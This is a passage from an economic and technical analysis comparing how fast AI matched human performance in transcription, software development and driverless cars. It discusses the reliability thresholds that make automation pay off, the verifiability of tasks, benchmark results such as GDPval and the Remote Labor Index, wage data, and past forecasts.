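which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L+v}{w+L}$$

The amounts in the table are invented, but they show how widely the threshold varies.

| Task | Wage saved (w) | Loss from an error (L) | Checking (v) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of captions for a home video | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0 | 6% |
| One minute of medical dictation | $1.50 | $50 | $0.50 | 98% |
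| Two-hour software repair, internal tool | $200 | $100 | $40 | 47% |
| Two-hour software repair, payment system | $200 | $20,000 | $40 | 99.2% |
| Ten-mile taxi trip | $8 | $300,000 | $0.50 | 99.9975% |

The threshold varies almost as much within a field as between fields. Karpathy makes a similar point about software. A mistake in a hobby project hardly matters, but one in production code can leak the personal data of millions of people.

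If checking costs as much as doing the work, v equals w and the threshold is 100%, so no machine is good enough. A taxi company with a supervised car is in this position because someone has to watch the road for the whole trip. A developer, by contrast, can often review in minutes code that would have taken hours to write. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that this kind of review has allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability. Driverless cars had no such intermediate stage and started to save wages only when one remote assistant could serve dozens of cars.

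The formula assumes that the person never fails, but human drivers also crash. If they crash on one trip in 26,500, the expected loss per trip is about $11. Including that loss lowers the threshold to one crash in about 16,000 trips, so a company could save money with cars that crashed 1.7 times as often as people.

In practice, the loss from a crash, L, is probably larger when a machine is driving. Cruise's programme shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. If each injury crash had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending a business worth $1 billion, L would rise by $1 million and the threshold would become one injury crash in about 69,000 trips. Waymo's actual rate is lower, at about one in 149,000.

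L is also hard to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,010, but a company that has seen 100 errors has a 90% chance of having seen only the $10 kind. If so, it would set its threshold far too low.

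More thorough checking can reduce the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the depth of checking as a choice. In its model, deeper checks cost more and catch more errors, and the worker redoes the task whenever a check finds one. If spending $100 instead of $40 on reviewing the payment repair cut the average loss from $20,000 to $2,000, break-even reliability would fall from 99.2% to 95.5%.

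If people could predict which tasks a machine would fail, they could keep those tasks for themselves. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as general assistants and customer-service agents, running each task five times. Accuracy rose quickly, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on the general-assistant tasks it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Neither set of tasks covers software development, so these results may not apply to coding agents.

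### How cheaply people can check success

Machines are also easier to train when their work is easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works only if there is a quick and accurate way to tell which attempts succeeded.

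Wei gives five conditions. The table applies them to the three fields.

| Condition | Software, with tests | Speech, with reference transcripts | Driving on public roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is correct | Mostly | Mostly | For crashes, yes |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | Yes, once someone has typed the reference | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only as many as there are cars |
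| The result closely reflects quality | Only for what the tests cover | Yes, apart from errors in the reference | Only over millions of miles |
| Solutions can be ranked | Partly | Yes | Rarely, since most trips end safely |

At the mileage Waymo's cars were driving in February 2026, they would average fewer than three injury crashes a week. A software change that doubled the crash rate would raise the average to about five, but even without the change, about one week in seven would have five or more by chance, so a week of driving might not reveal the problem. A programmer can often find out within minutes, by running tests, that a change has broken something.

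Speech recognition fits Wei's claim poorly. Researchers could score recognisers automatically before Lippmann's 1997 review, yet the machines took another 20 years to match professional transcribers. This is weak evidence against his claim, which is mainly about reinforcement learning, a method he thinks has only recently begun to work in general. But it does show that a task can be easy to score for decades before anyone has a method that uses the scores.

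Fast progress on benchmarks may also partly reflect a selection effect in which tasks people can turn into benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) tries to avoid this selection effect by rating how feasible reinforcement learning is for tasks across many occupations. But its scoring instructions include the claim that such training works best where outcomes are verifiable, so its ratings can't be used to test that claim.

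Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a related argument about adoption in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of doing work by machine to keep falling while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. Their model is theoretical, but the shortage of reviewers at the software company described earlier fits it.

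### What the tests miss

If Wei is right, AI should improve least at whatever the tests don't measure. Software is a good place to check this, because the same piece of code can be judged on several qualities. Maintainers reject many AI repairs that pass their projects' tests, and there is a similar gap between whether code passes tests and whether it is secure.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task asked for working software without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. For example, a program might import ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files where it shouldn't. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced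 code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

So at least 65% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. In an earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 57% of the tasks, and 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results don't measure a trend, but they suggest that security has improved more slowly than the ability to write working programs.

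The 25% figure is too pessimistic for ordinary code because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts at 48 tasks, and code that was both working and secure in 86.7%. For six tasks, the code was insecure in all five attempts. Asking for security raised the combined rate only to 87.9%, because more programs failed to work.

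Neither study shows that agents write less secure code than people. Every task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues comes from a security hole that was already in real software. The benchmark also shows that a program can check code for security once someone has written the attack. If developers start training models on such attacks, the security gap should close quickly, according to Wei's argument.

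Maintainability is harder to test, because problems appear only when someone changes the code later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had agents extend code that either a person or an agent had written. Both versions passed the same existing tests. The agents usually did worse when they built on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, though in four of the 16 comparisons they did as well or better. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference, but small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors explained more of it.

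In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They gave agents sequences of three changes to the same project and ran each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, but two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and did not already solve the next task.

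On this second account, tests can catch most of the maintenance problem. However, the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change was 17 lines. The largest drop in the first study came on a benchmark with longer changes across several files, so tests may miss more as projects grow. In both studies the next maintainer was an agent, so neither shows how well people could maintain the code.

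### Data and the cost of practice

The best evidence that data matters comes from comparing languages within speech recognition, where the task and scoring stay roughly the same but the supply of recorded speech differs enormously. Good recognisers make few errors in English and Spanish, while models built for Dagbani, Twi and Ewe still get more than half of words wrong. Recording conditions account for some of this difference, but when a developer adds a language with plenty of data, much of the gap usually disappears.

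Software has an unusual advantage because public projects contain both code and a way to check it. Pan and colleagues made 300 maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 projects, and for 192 of them they could use tests the developers had already written. Speech recordings are also plentiful, but someone has to transcribe them, and careful transcription takes many times as long as the recording.

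The number of miles driven is probably not the main constraint on autonomous driving. Tesla's customers use its supervised system on most American roads, so Tesla presumably collects far more data than Waymo does from a few thousand taxis, but Waymo has been much quicker to run cars without a driver. Waymo also uses more sensors, which may make up for having less data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Karpathy expects Tesla's approach to scale better eventually because it relies on fewer sensors, though he used to run Tesla's programme.

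Mistakes made during training do far more harm in some fields than in others. A coding agent can try a thousand bad repairs and delete them, and a speech recogniser can mishear a recording without harming anyone, but a driverless car that learned by crashing would injure people. Simulation removes much of this danger, because engineers can replay one dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. They can add a flooded road or an officer's hand signal once they know it causes trouble, but Waymo had to recall its cars over both after they failed on real streets.

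### Rare situations and broad tasks

In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Granger argues that tests of AI omit abilities that everyone takes for granted in people, such as avoiding bizarre and disastrous mistakes, which employers don't test for in applicants. His driving example is a partly automated car that hit the side of a truck at high speed, apparently because its software mistook the truck for sky. Granger's view that driverless cars were a long way off is now out of date, but his handwriting example is less dated.

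By the late 1990s, researchers thought they had nearly solved handwriting recognition. Then websites began using CAPTCHAs, distorted letters that people could read easily, and the recognisers failed badly on them. According to Granger, about 14 years passed before anyone published a method that reliably read many of the popular kinds of CAPTCHA. The recognisers had learned to read the handwriting in their test collections, which was a narrower skill than reading letters in general.

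A long tail of rare situations can slow progress even when engineers keep fixing faults. Suppose ten kinds of situation cause half of a car's failures, 100 rarer kinds cause the next quarter, and 1,000 cause the next eighth. Halving the failures takes ten fixes the first time, 100 the second and 1,000 the third. Each nine can then take the same amount of work, as Karpathy describes, only if each improvement covers many situations.

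But all three fields have a long tail of rare cases, so the long tail alone can't explain why they progressed at different speeds. The fields differ in who handles those cases. People can leave a strange accent to a human transcriber and an obscure bug to an experienced developer. A car that meets something strange at 40 mph has to handle it immediately, which is why operators restrict where their cars go.

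The breadth of a task explains even less. Karpathy regards driving as one specialised job and software as a far broader one, but the gap in software has closed faster. Patel suggested to him that driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing, while today's general models come with much of both. Karpathy only partly agreed, since these models still have many shortcomings. If Patel is right, a driverless-car project that began today would progress faster than Waymo did, and some of the delay in driving came from starting early.

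### Acting in the physical world

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or board games than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sensing and movement over hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning only recently. People therefore underestimate the difficulty of skills they use without effort.

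The observation fits software development, which needs little perception and no movement. It also fits the early years of speech recognition, when machines were poor at identifying sounds, but it fits less well now that machines match people on clear recordings. It does not fit Waymo's recent failures, which mostly involve temporary rules. The software could detect the floodwater that the cars drove into, which suggests a failure of judgement rather than perception.

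A car also has to act in real time, so it can't spend an hour on a difficult junction or try five manoeuvres and keep the best. Patel guesses that this limits cars to much smaller models than the ones that write code, and Karpathy thinks that is roughly right. Even stopping to wait for help can block traffic, as it did during the San Francisco power cuts. Karpathy believes that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," because software can be changed and copied almost instantly. Wei also thinks digital work progresses faster because developers can try things out quickly.

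### What the three fields can separate

Comparisons within a field suggest that checking and data both affect how quickly a gap closes. The evidence for checking is the difference between working code and secure code, and the evidence for data is the difference between languages. Neither breadth nor easy scoring is enough to explain the pattern on its own. Software development is broad, yet its gap has closed quickly, and speech recognition was easy to score for decades without its gap closing quickly.

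The explanations for driving are much harder to separate, because several of them follow from how rarely human drivers crash. This sets a high standard for the machine, makes software changes slow to test, and leaves few serious crashes to learn from. Driving is also physical, and a mistake can kill someone. Companies have also spent very different amounts on the three fields, so even a perfect match between an explanation and the order in which the gaps closed would prove little.

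Making coffee is a physical task in which failure does little harm and anyone can see whether the coffee is made. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes on this task, while leading models of the same period managed several hours in software. This suggests that physical work is hard for AI even when little is at stake. But this is a single task, and robots practise much more slowly than programs, so the result does not show whether the difficulty comes from perception and movement or from a lack of practice.

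## How is the size of a gap related to economic value?

The size of a capability gap is a poor guide to its economic value. American employers pay drivers and software developers similar amounts in total, but AI has advanced much faster in software. Transcribers earn only about a hundredth as much in total, and machines caught up with them first, on clear speech. AI's earnings depend more on whether a machine that still makes mistakes can save someone money. A software tool often can, but a self-driving taxi saves the driver's wage only once it can drive alone.

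### Wages, revenue and investment

The economic value of a field can mean what people earn from the work, what AI companies earn by doing it, or what investors spend on improving the AI. The best data are on wages. The table shows the number of US employees multiplied by their mean pay in May 2025, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupation | Employees | Mean yearly wage | Estimated wage bill |
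|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| All drivers of motor vehicles | 4,365,780 | $52,980 | $231 billion |
| Heavy lorry drivers only | 2,062,040 | $59,710 | $123 billion |
| Taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs only | 289,580 | $41,300 | $12 billion |
| Medical transcriptionists | 41,550 | $41,710 | $1.7 billion |
| Court reporters and live captioners | 12,870 | $78,760 | $1.0 billion |

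These figures leave out the self-employed, including many drivers who find passengers through apps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* gives 17,700 jobs in 2024, compared with 12,870 employees in the table, probably because it includes the self-employed.

Wages also exclude unpaid work. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which takes 110 billion hours at an average of 30 mph. The drivers in the table work about 9 billion hours a year if all are full-time, and they spend some of that time loading and waiting. If the other 100 billion hours are worth $10 each to the people driving, unpaid driving is worth about $1 trillion a year, more than four times what the drivers in the table earn.

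A speech recogniser that saved every doctor in the United States five minutes a day could be worth more than one that replaced every medical transcriptionist. Five minutes is about 1% of a doctor's working day. The country employs about 755,000 physicians at a mean wage of $277,260, so 1% of their time costs $2.1 billion a year, which is more than all medical transcriptionists earn.

Official statistics do not track AI revenue by field, so only rough estimates are possible. Waymo gives a little over 600,000 rides a week. At an assumed average fare of $20, that comes to about $620 million a year, which is 0.3% of the wage bill for all drivers and about 5% of the wages of taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. Fares, unlike wages, also have to cover the cost of the car.

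Income from coding tools is hard to isolate because the same subscription often covers other work. If all employed American developers had a $200-a-month subscription, they would spend about $4 billion a year, or 1.6% of their wages. Actual revenue could be higher, since the tools sell worldwide and heavy users often pay by usage. Potential revenue from transcription is much lower. A company that replaced every medical transcriptionist and court reporter and charged half their wages would take in less than $1.4 billion a year.

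Investment is the hardest to divide between fields. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Much of this money pays for general models, which may write code, draft reports and transcribe speech. Spending on driverless cars is easier to identify because a sensor-equipped taxi and its depot have no other use. Developers of these cars have spent many billions of dollars, most of it before they had significant income from passengers.

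### Do valuable fields attract the money that closes their gaps?

Progress has not been faster in the fields with larger wage bills, even though a large wage bill should attract investment and so speed up progress. Driving and software have similar wage bills, and driving is worth far more once unpaid driving is counted, yet the gap in driving has closed more slowly. Transcription has by far the smallest wage bill, but it was the first of the three fields in which a company claimed parity.

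Three cases are too few to rule out a link between the size of a gap and its economic value. Transcribers' wages also understate the incentive to develop speech recognition, which people use to dictate messages and give spoken commands. Software development probably benefits from investment aimed at the much larger market for all the work people do on computers, while driverless-car companies have no such spillover to help pay for their fleets.

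A payoff is also worth less to an investor the longer it takes to arrive. Waymo took eleven years to carry its first public passengers without a driver. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a dollar due in eleven years is worth 35 cents today. Coding tools could start earning revenue within months of release, which made further spending easier to justify. Progress therefore attracts investment as well as resulting from it, so the large sums now going into software do not prove that money closed the gap.

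Economic value and gap size are more clearly related within speech recognition. The languages that recognisers handle well, such as English and Spanish, have many more paying customers than Dagbani or Ewe. The task is the same across languages while the market size varies, so this comparison is cleaner than one between autonomous driving and software development. It is still imperfect, because widely spoken languages also have more recordings made for non-commercial reasons.

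Money seems to help most when developers already know how to use it to reduce errors. In speech recognition, they can buy recordings and transcripts. In autonomous driving, they can buy more cars and hire more engineers, but the remaining failures are rare and varied.

### Can AI earn money before it matches people?

AI can capture some of a field's economic value even while a wide gap remains between its abilities and people's. Developers pay for coding tools even though many of the results are unusable, because the break-even reliability, the success rate at which a tool becomes worth using, is low for many coding jobs.

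The port of Bun gives a rough idea of how much of the wages an AI replaces its seller can capture. The work would have taken three developers about a year, or about $444,000 at the mean American wage for developers. The AI cost about $165,000 at list price, about 37% of those wages. The project was unusually suitable for AI, and the figure leaves out the time Bun's creator spent supervising.

Driverless rides are close to the opposite case, because the company has to pay a safety driver even if the car rarely needs help. Reducing disengagements from one every 100 miles to one every 1,000 is a large engineering advance but saves no wages.

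Once cars no longer need a driver, revenue depends mostly on how many there are and where they are allowed to operate. Waymo's revenue, estimated at 0.3% of drivers' wages, is therefore a poor measure of how well its cars drive. Most of the value in this field is unavailable because of limits on where and when the cars can drive.

Tesla's supervised system is a partial exception. Its owners pay for a more comfortable drive, though they value this much less than being able to sleep or stay at home. A lorry company gains little from the same product because it still has to pay the driver.

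### What happens to the price once machines are good enough?

When several companies can automate the same work, competition should push the price down towards the cost of computing. Most of the benefit then goes to users, and the sellers' revenue understates it. Economists call the difference between what users are willing to pay and what they do pay the consumer surplus. Stanford HAI estimates the American consumer surplus from all uses of generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026, of which speech is a small part.

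Speech recognition offers a more direct test. A medical transcriptionist earning the mean wage of $20.05 an hour costs about $1.34 per minute of audio, assuming each minute takes four minutes to transcribe. IBM's careful transcribers took 12 to 14 minutes, which would cost $4.00 to $4.70 at the same wage. Anyone can download a large Whisper model for free and pay only for the computer that runs it.

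The study of religious radio by Bestvater and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe 172,000 hours of broadcasts. At $1.34 a minute, human transcription would have cost nearly $14 million in wages. OpenAI did not need to earn anything from the project for the researchers to benefit. The benefit was probably well below $14 million, though, because a research centre would hardly have paid that much. It would have studied a small sample instead, or not done the study.

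This supports the idea that revenue can be small compared with the benefit, but it does not show that the price falls because the gap has closed. Whisper was free while it still made about twice as many errors on radio as careful transcribers. Competition between developers and the low cost of copying software can lower the price well before recognisers match human transcribers. Companies can still charge for recognition in conditions where free recognisers do badly.

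The number of medical transcriptionist jobs fell from close to 100,000 in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical transcriptionists* (2001), to 41,550 in May 2025. Pay has not kept up with inflation. In 1999 the middle half of transcriptionists earned between $9.70 and $13.54 an hour, or about $19 to $26 in 2025 dollars, because consumer prices have nearly doubled. The median in 2025 was $19.43, near the bottom of that range.

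The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* attributes the falling need for these workers to speech recognition, which lets doctors record their notes directly and lets each transcriptionist handle more work. Moving work abroad may also have contributed. The remaining transcriptionists mostly listen to recordings and correct drafts written by speech recognition software. The agency expects a further decline of only 4% by 2035, so people are still needed to check the text even though software can write most of it.

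Cheaper code, by contrast, may increase demand for software. Companies usually want much more software than they can afford, while hospitals need a limited number of transcripts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035.

### GDPval: tests built from well-paid work

Comparing whole fields gives little evidence about whether better-paid work is harder for AI. Some benchmarks give more direct evidence because they use work that has a price. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) describes a test that OpenAI built from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those that people do mainly on a computer. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year, more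 than a quarter of all American wages.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared an AI's product with the human one without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

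In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products at least as good as the expert's. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gave much higher scores:

| Model | Products at least as good as the expert's |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models it tests. A tie also counts in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score somewhat more than 50%. Even so, the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is too large to be due to ties.

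Newer models do not always do better. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) version of GDPval, which scores models with Elo ratings, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, this means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

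GDPval also makes the work easier than it is in an office. The request contains all the necessary information, nobody has to talk to a client, and the model hands in its work once. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did worse in many occupations where people have to build relationships over time or figure out what a client really wants.

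### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

AI systems look far less capable on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, animation and audio. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

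At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The newest scores from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, or 51 and 50 projects. Part of the rise came from better tools around the models. In the July tests, agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic sent weak work back for revision.

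GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the AI's product with a professional's, so the main difference is probably the kind of work. Much of GDPval consists of documents, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need 3D models, video or sound. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude.

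A client who only looked at the picture might have accepted it. An AI judge made the same kind of mistake. The Center for AI Safety had adjusted the judge to match human decisions on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Checking this work properly means opening the files in professional software, which adds to the cost of delegating it.

Economic value also depends on the cost of attempts, including failed ones. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8%, each accepted project could cost up to about $950, compared with an average price of about $600. The actual cost was lower because many projects did not use the whole budget. However, someone would also have had to inspect about six products to find one good one. A business would do better to use AI only for the kinds of project it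 usually gets right.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

### Are expensive tasks harder for AI?

Higher-priced software tasks do not seem to be harder for AI. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's model o1 could solve it.

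The Remote Labor Index reports a similar result for time. Agents' success rates do not fall on tasks that take people longer, and if anything rise slightly. Agents still cannot do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music by ear or testing a game as it runs. They can finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes, when a person would need hours.

A freelancer's price mostly reflects how many hours the work takes and how many people can do it, which have little to do with what makes a task hard for AI. A long, expensive job may consist of many routine steps that a model can do quickly, while a $50 job may depend on hearing or on operating an unfamiliar program. A model that fails most cheap tasks may therefore already do some expensive ones well.

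This holds only for the price of doing the work. A costly mistake still raises break-even reliability, however cheap the task.

### Why have hour-long abilities not automated more work?

In early 2025 the best models could complete about half of METR's hour-long software tasks, yet people were still writing emails themselves, even though most emails take less than an hour to write. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives three main explanations for this.

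Time horizons depend heavily on the field. Ho cites a calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, but that ability did not carry over to other work. By contrast, he mentions a test of simple computer tasks with a median length of about two minutes. People succeeded on about 73% of them and the best AI on just over 40%.

Another is that much work needs a success rate well above 50%, and time horizons are far shorter at those higher rates. Ho admits it is unclear what rate most work needs.

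He also argues that real tasks depend on context the model lacks. To answer an email about a possible job, an assistant may need to know what the two people said over lunch and what kind of work the recipient wants. Supplying this context would mean recording much of people's daily lives, which creates privacy and security problems. Cutting a job into one-minute pieces does not help, because each piece depends on the others.

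The argument about context has held up best. GDPval scores still drop when the request leaves out context, and maintainers still reject working code because it breaks unwritten conventions. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on a revised version of the computer test, so the gap in Ho's example has largely closed. The length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability has also grown from minutes to hours.

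A simpler reply to Ho is that people have been slow to use tools that already work. He cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 14% said they did not understand how to use them. This is weak evidence against slow adoption, since people who have never tried a tool may not know whether it would help.

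METR's Thomas Kwa agreed with Ho that horizons vary between fields. In the discussion of the essay, another reader predicted that AI would improve more slowly on benchmarks that closely track economic output. Kwa expected such benchmarks to be harder by a constant factor, but he expected AI to improve on them at a similar rate.

The Remote Labor Index fits Kwa's prediction better so far. The odds of success rose about tenfold in less than a year after its launch. On METR's software tasks, the same rise would take about 17 months, assuming a typical slope and a doubling time of 131 days. Better tools explain some of the difference. The best agents still fail nearly four in five projects.

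## How well have forecasts for the three fields held up?

Forecasters were about right on speech recognition, too optimistic about driving and often too cautious about software. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to match people in all three fields within about three years of one another. Companies promised driverless cars by dates between 2017 and 2021 and missed nearly all of them. Some recent software forecasts have been too optimistic and others too cautious, partly because predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting useful work.

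### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times since. The table shows when the respondents' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of success.

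| Task or job | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" | 7.8 years (early 2024) | Roughly on time for noise, unproven for accents |
| Write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 8.2 years (mid-2024) | Up to three years early |
| Truck driver | about 11 years (2027) | Not yet due, but probably too early |

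The standard in the speech question was "as well as a typical human can", and the casual listeners in the Hamburg experiment fit that description. Whisper Large v3 Turbo, which beat them in noise, came out in autumn 2024, a few months after the forecast date. Careful transcribers still did better on religious radio, but they are not typical listeners. The part of the question about accents remains unresolved because nobody has tested people and machines on the same wide range of accented speech.

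The forecasting question was about a system writing code for quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system could be given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. By 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write short Python functions from a description, but it had seen a great deal of sorting code in training. Whether it met the question's condition depends on whether that training counts as extra help.

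For truck drivers, the estimates ranged from 10.2 years among researchers who had studied in Asia to 13.2 years among those who had studied in Europe. The 2023 survey defines an occupation as automatable when "unaided machines" can do it better and more cheaply than workers, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Aurora's driverless trucks still get advice from remote staff, and no truck operator has published a crash rate to compare with human drivers'. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but only with unusually fast progress.

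These dates are less precise than they look, because only 33 people answered the question about speech and 36 the one about code. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But optimism alone can't explain the results, because the same group was probably too hopeful about lorries and too cautious about code.

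The researchers expected their own job, AI research, to take 80 to 124 years to automate, depending on where they had studied. That is about six to twelve times as long as they expected for lorry driving. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The most common answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", the group that includes programmers.

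### How much do the dates depend on the question?

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task. It defines "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year if it chose to. This is a much lower bar than a product that people use every day.

The researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments securely, working from a written specification without further help. Coding agents can probably already build one that works. The security requirement makes the forecast harder to judge, because agents' working code often has security holes.

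Respondents also gave different dates depending on how the survey asked the question. One group estimated the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Another group estimated the probability of this happening by set years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two because they don't know which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts also have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

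The changes between surveys are more informative, since the questions stayed nearly the same. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2042 in the latest survey, from December 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18, so respondents had repeatedly underestimated how much their views would change. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the date moved earlier for 21 of 32 individual tasks and later for the other 11.

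### Promises of driverless cars

Company forecasts for driving were much more confident than the surveys and turned out worse.

| Date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Invited riders from 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides for the public from October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan: self-driving cars on the market by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver-assistance systems |
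| August 2016 | Ford: cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft's John Zimmer: most Lyft rides driverless within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Tesla's Elon Musk: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless rides in 2022 and later shut down |
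| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,500 cars and somewhat under 90,000 trips a day in autumn 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Small service in Austin from June 2025 |

These companies had real progress to extrapolate from. In August 2012 Google announced that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo now operates would have only about 1.1 injury crashes over that distance, so an average driver would have a 32% chance of covering it without one. Google's cars also had someone ready to take over.

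Early test drives also made the remaining work look easier than it was. If Karpathy's "march of nines" is right, a car that handles nearly every junction may be only a third of the way to driving without human supervision. Companies had commercial reasons to name early dates too, because investors and engineers were choosing between rival projects and a cautious date would have attracted fewer of them.

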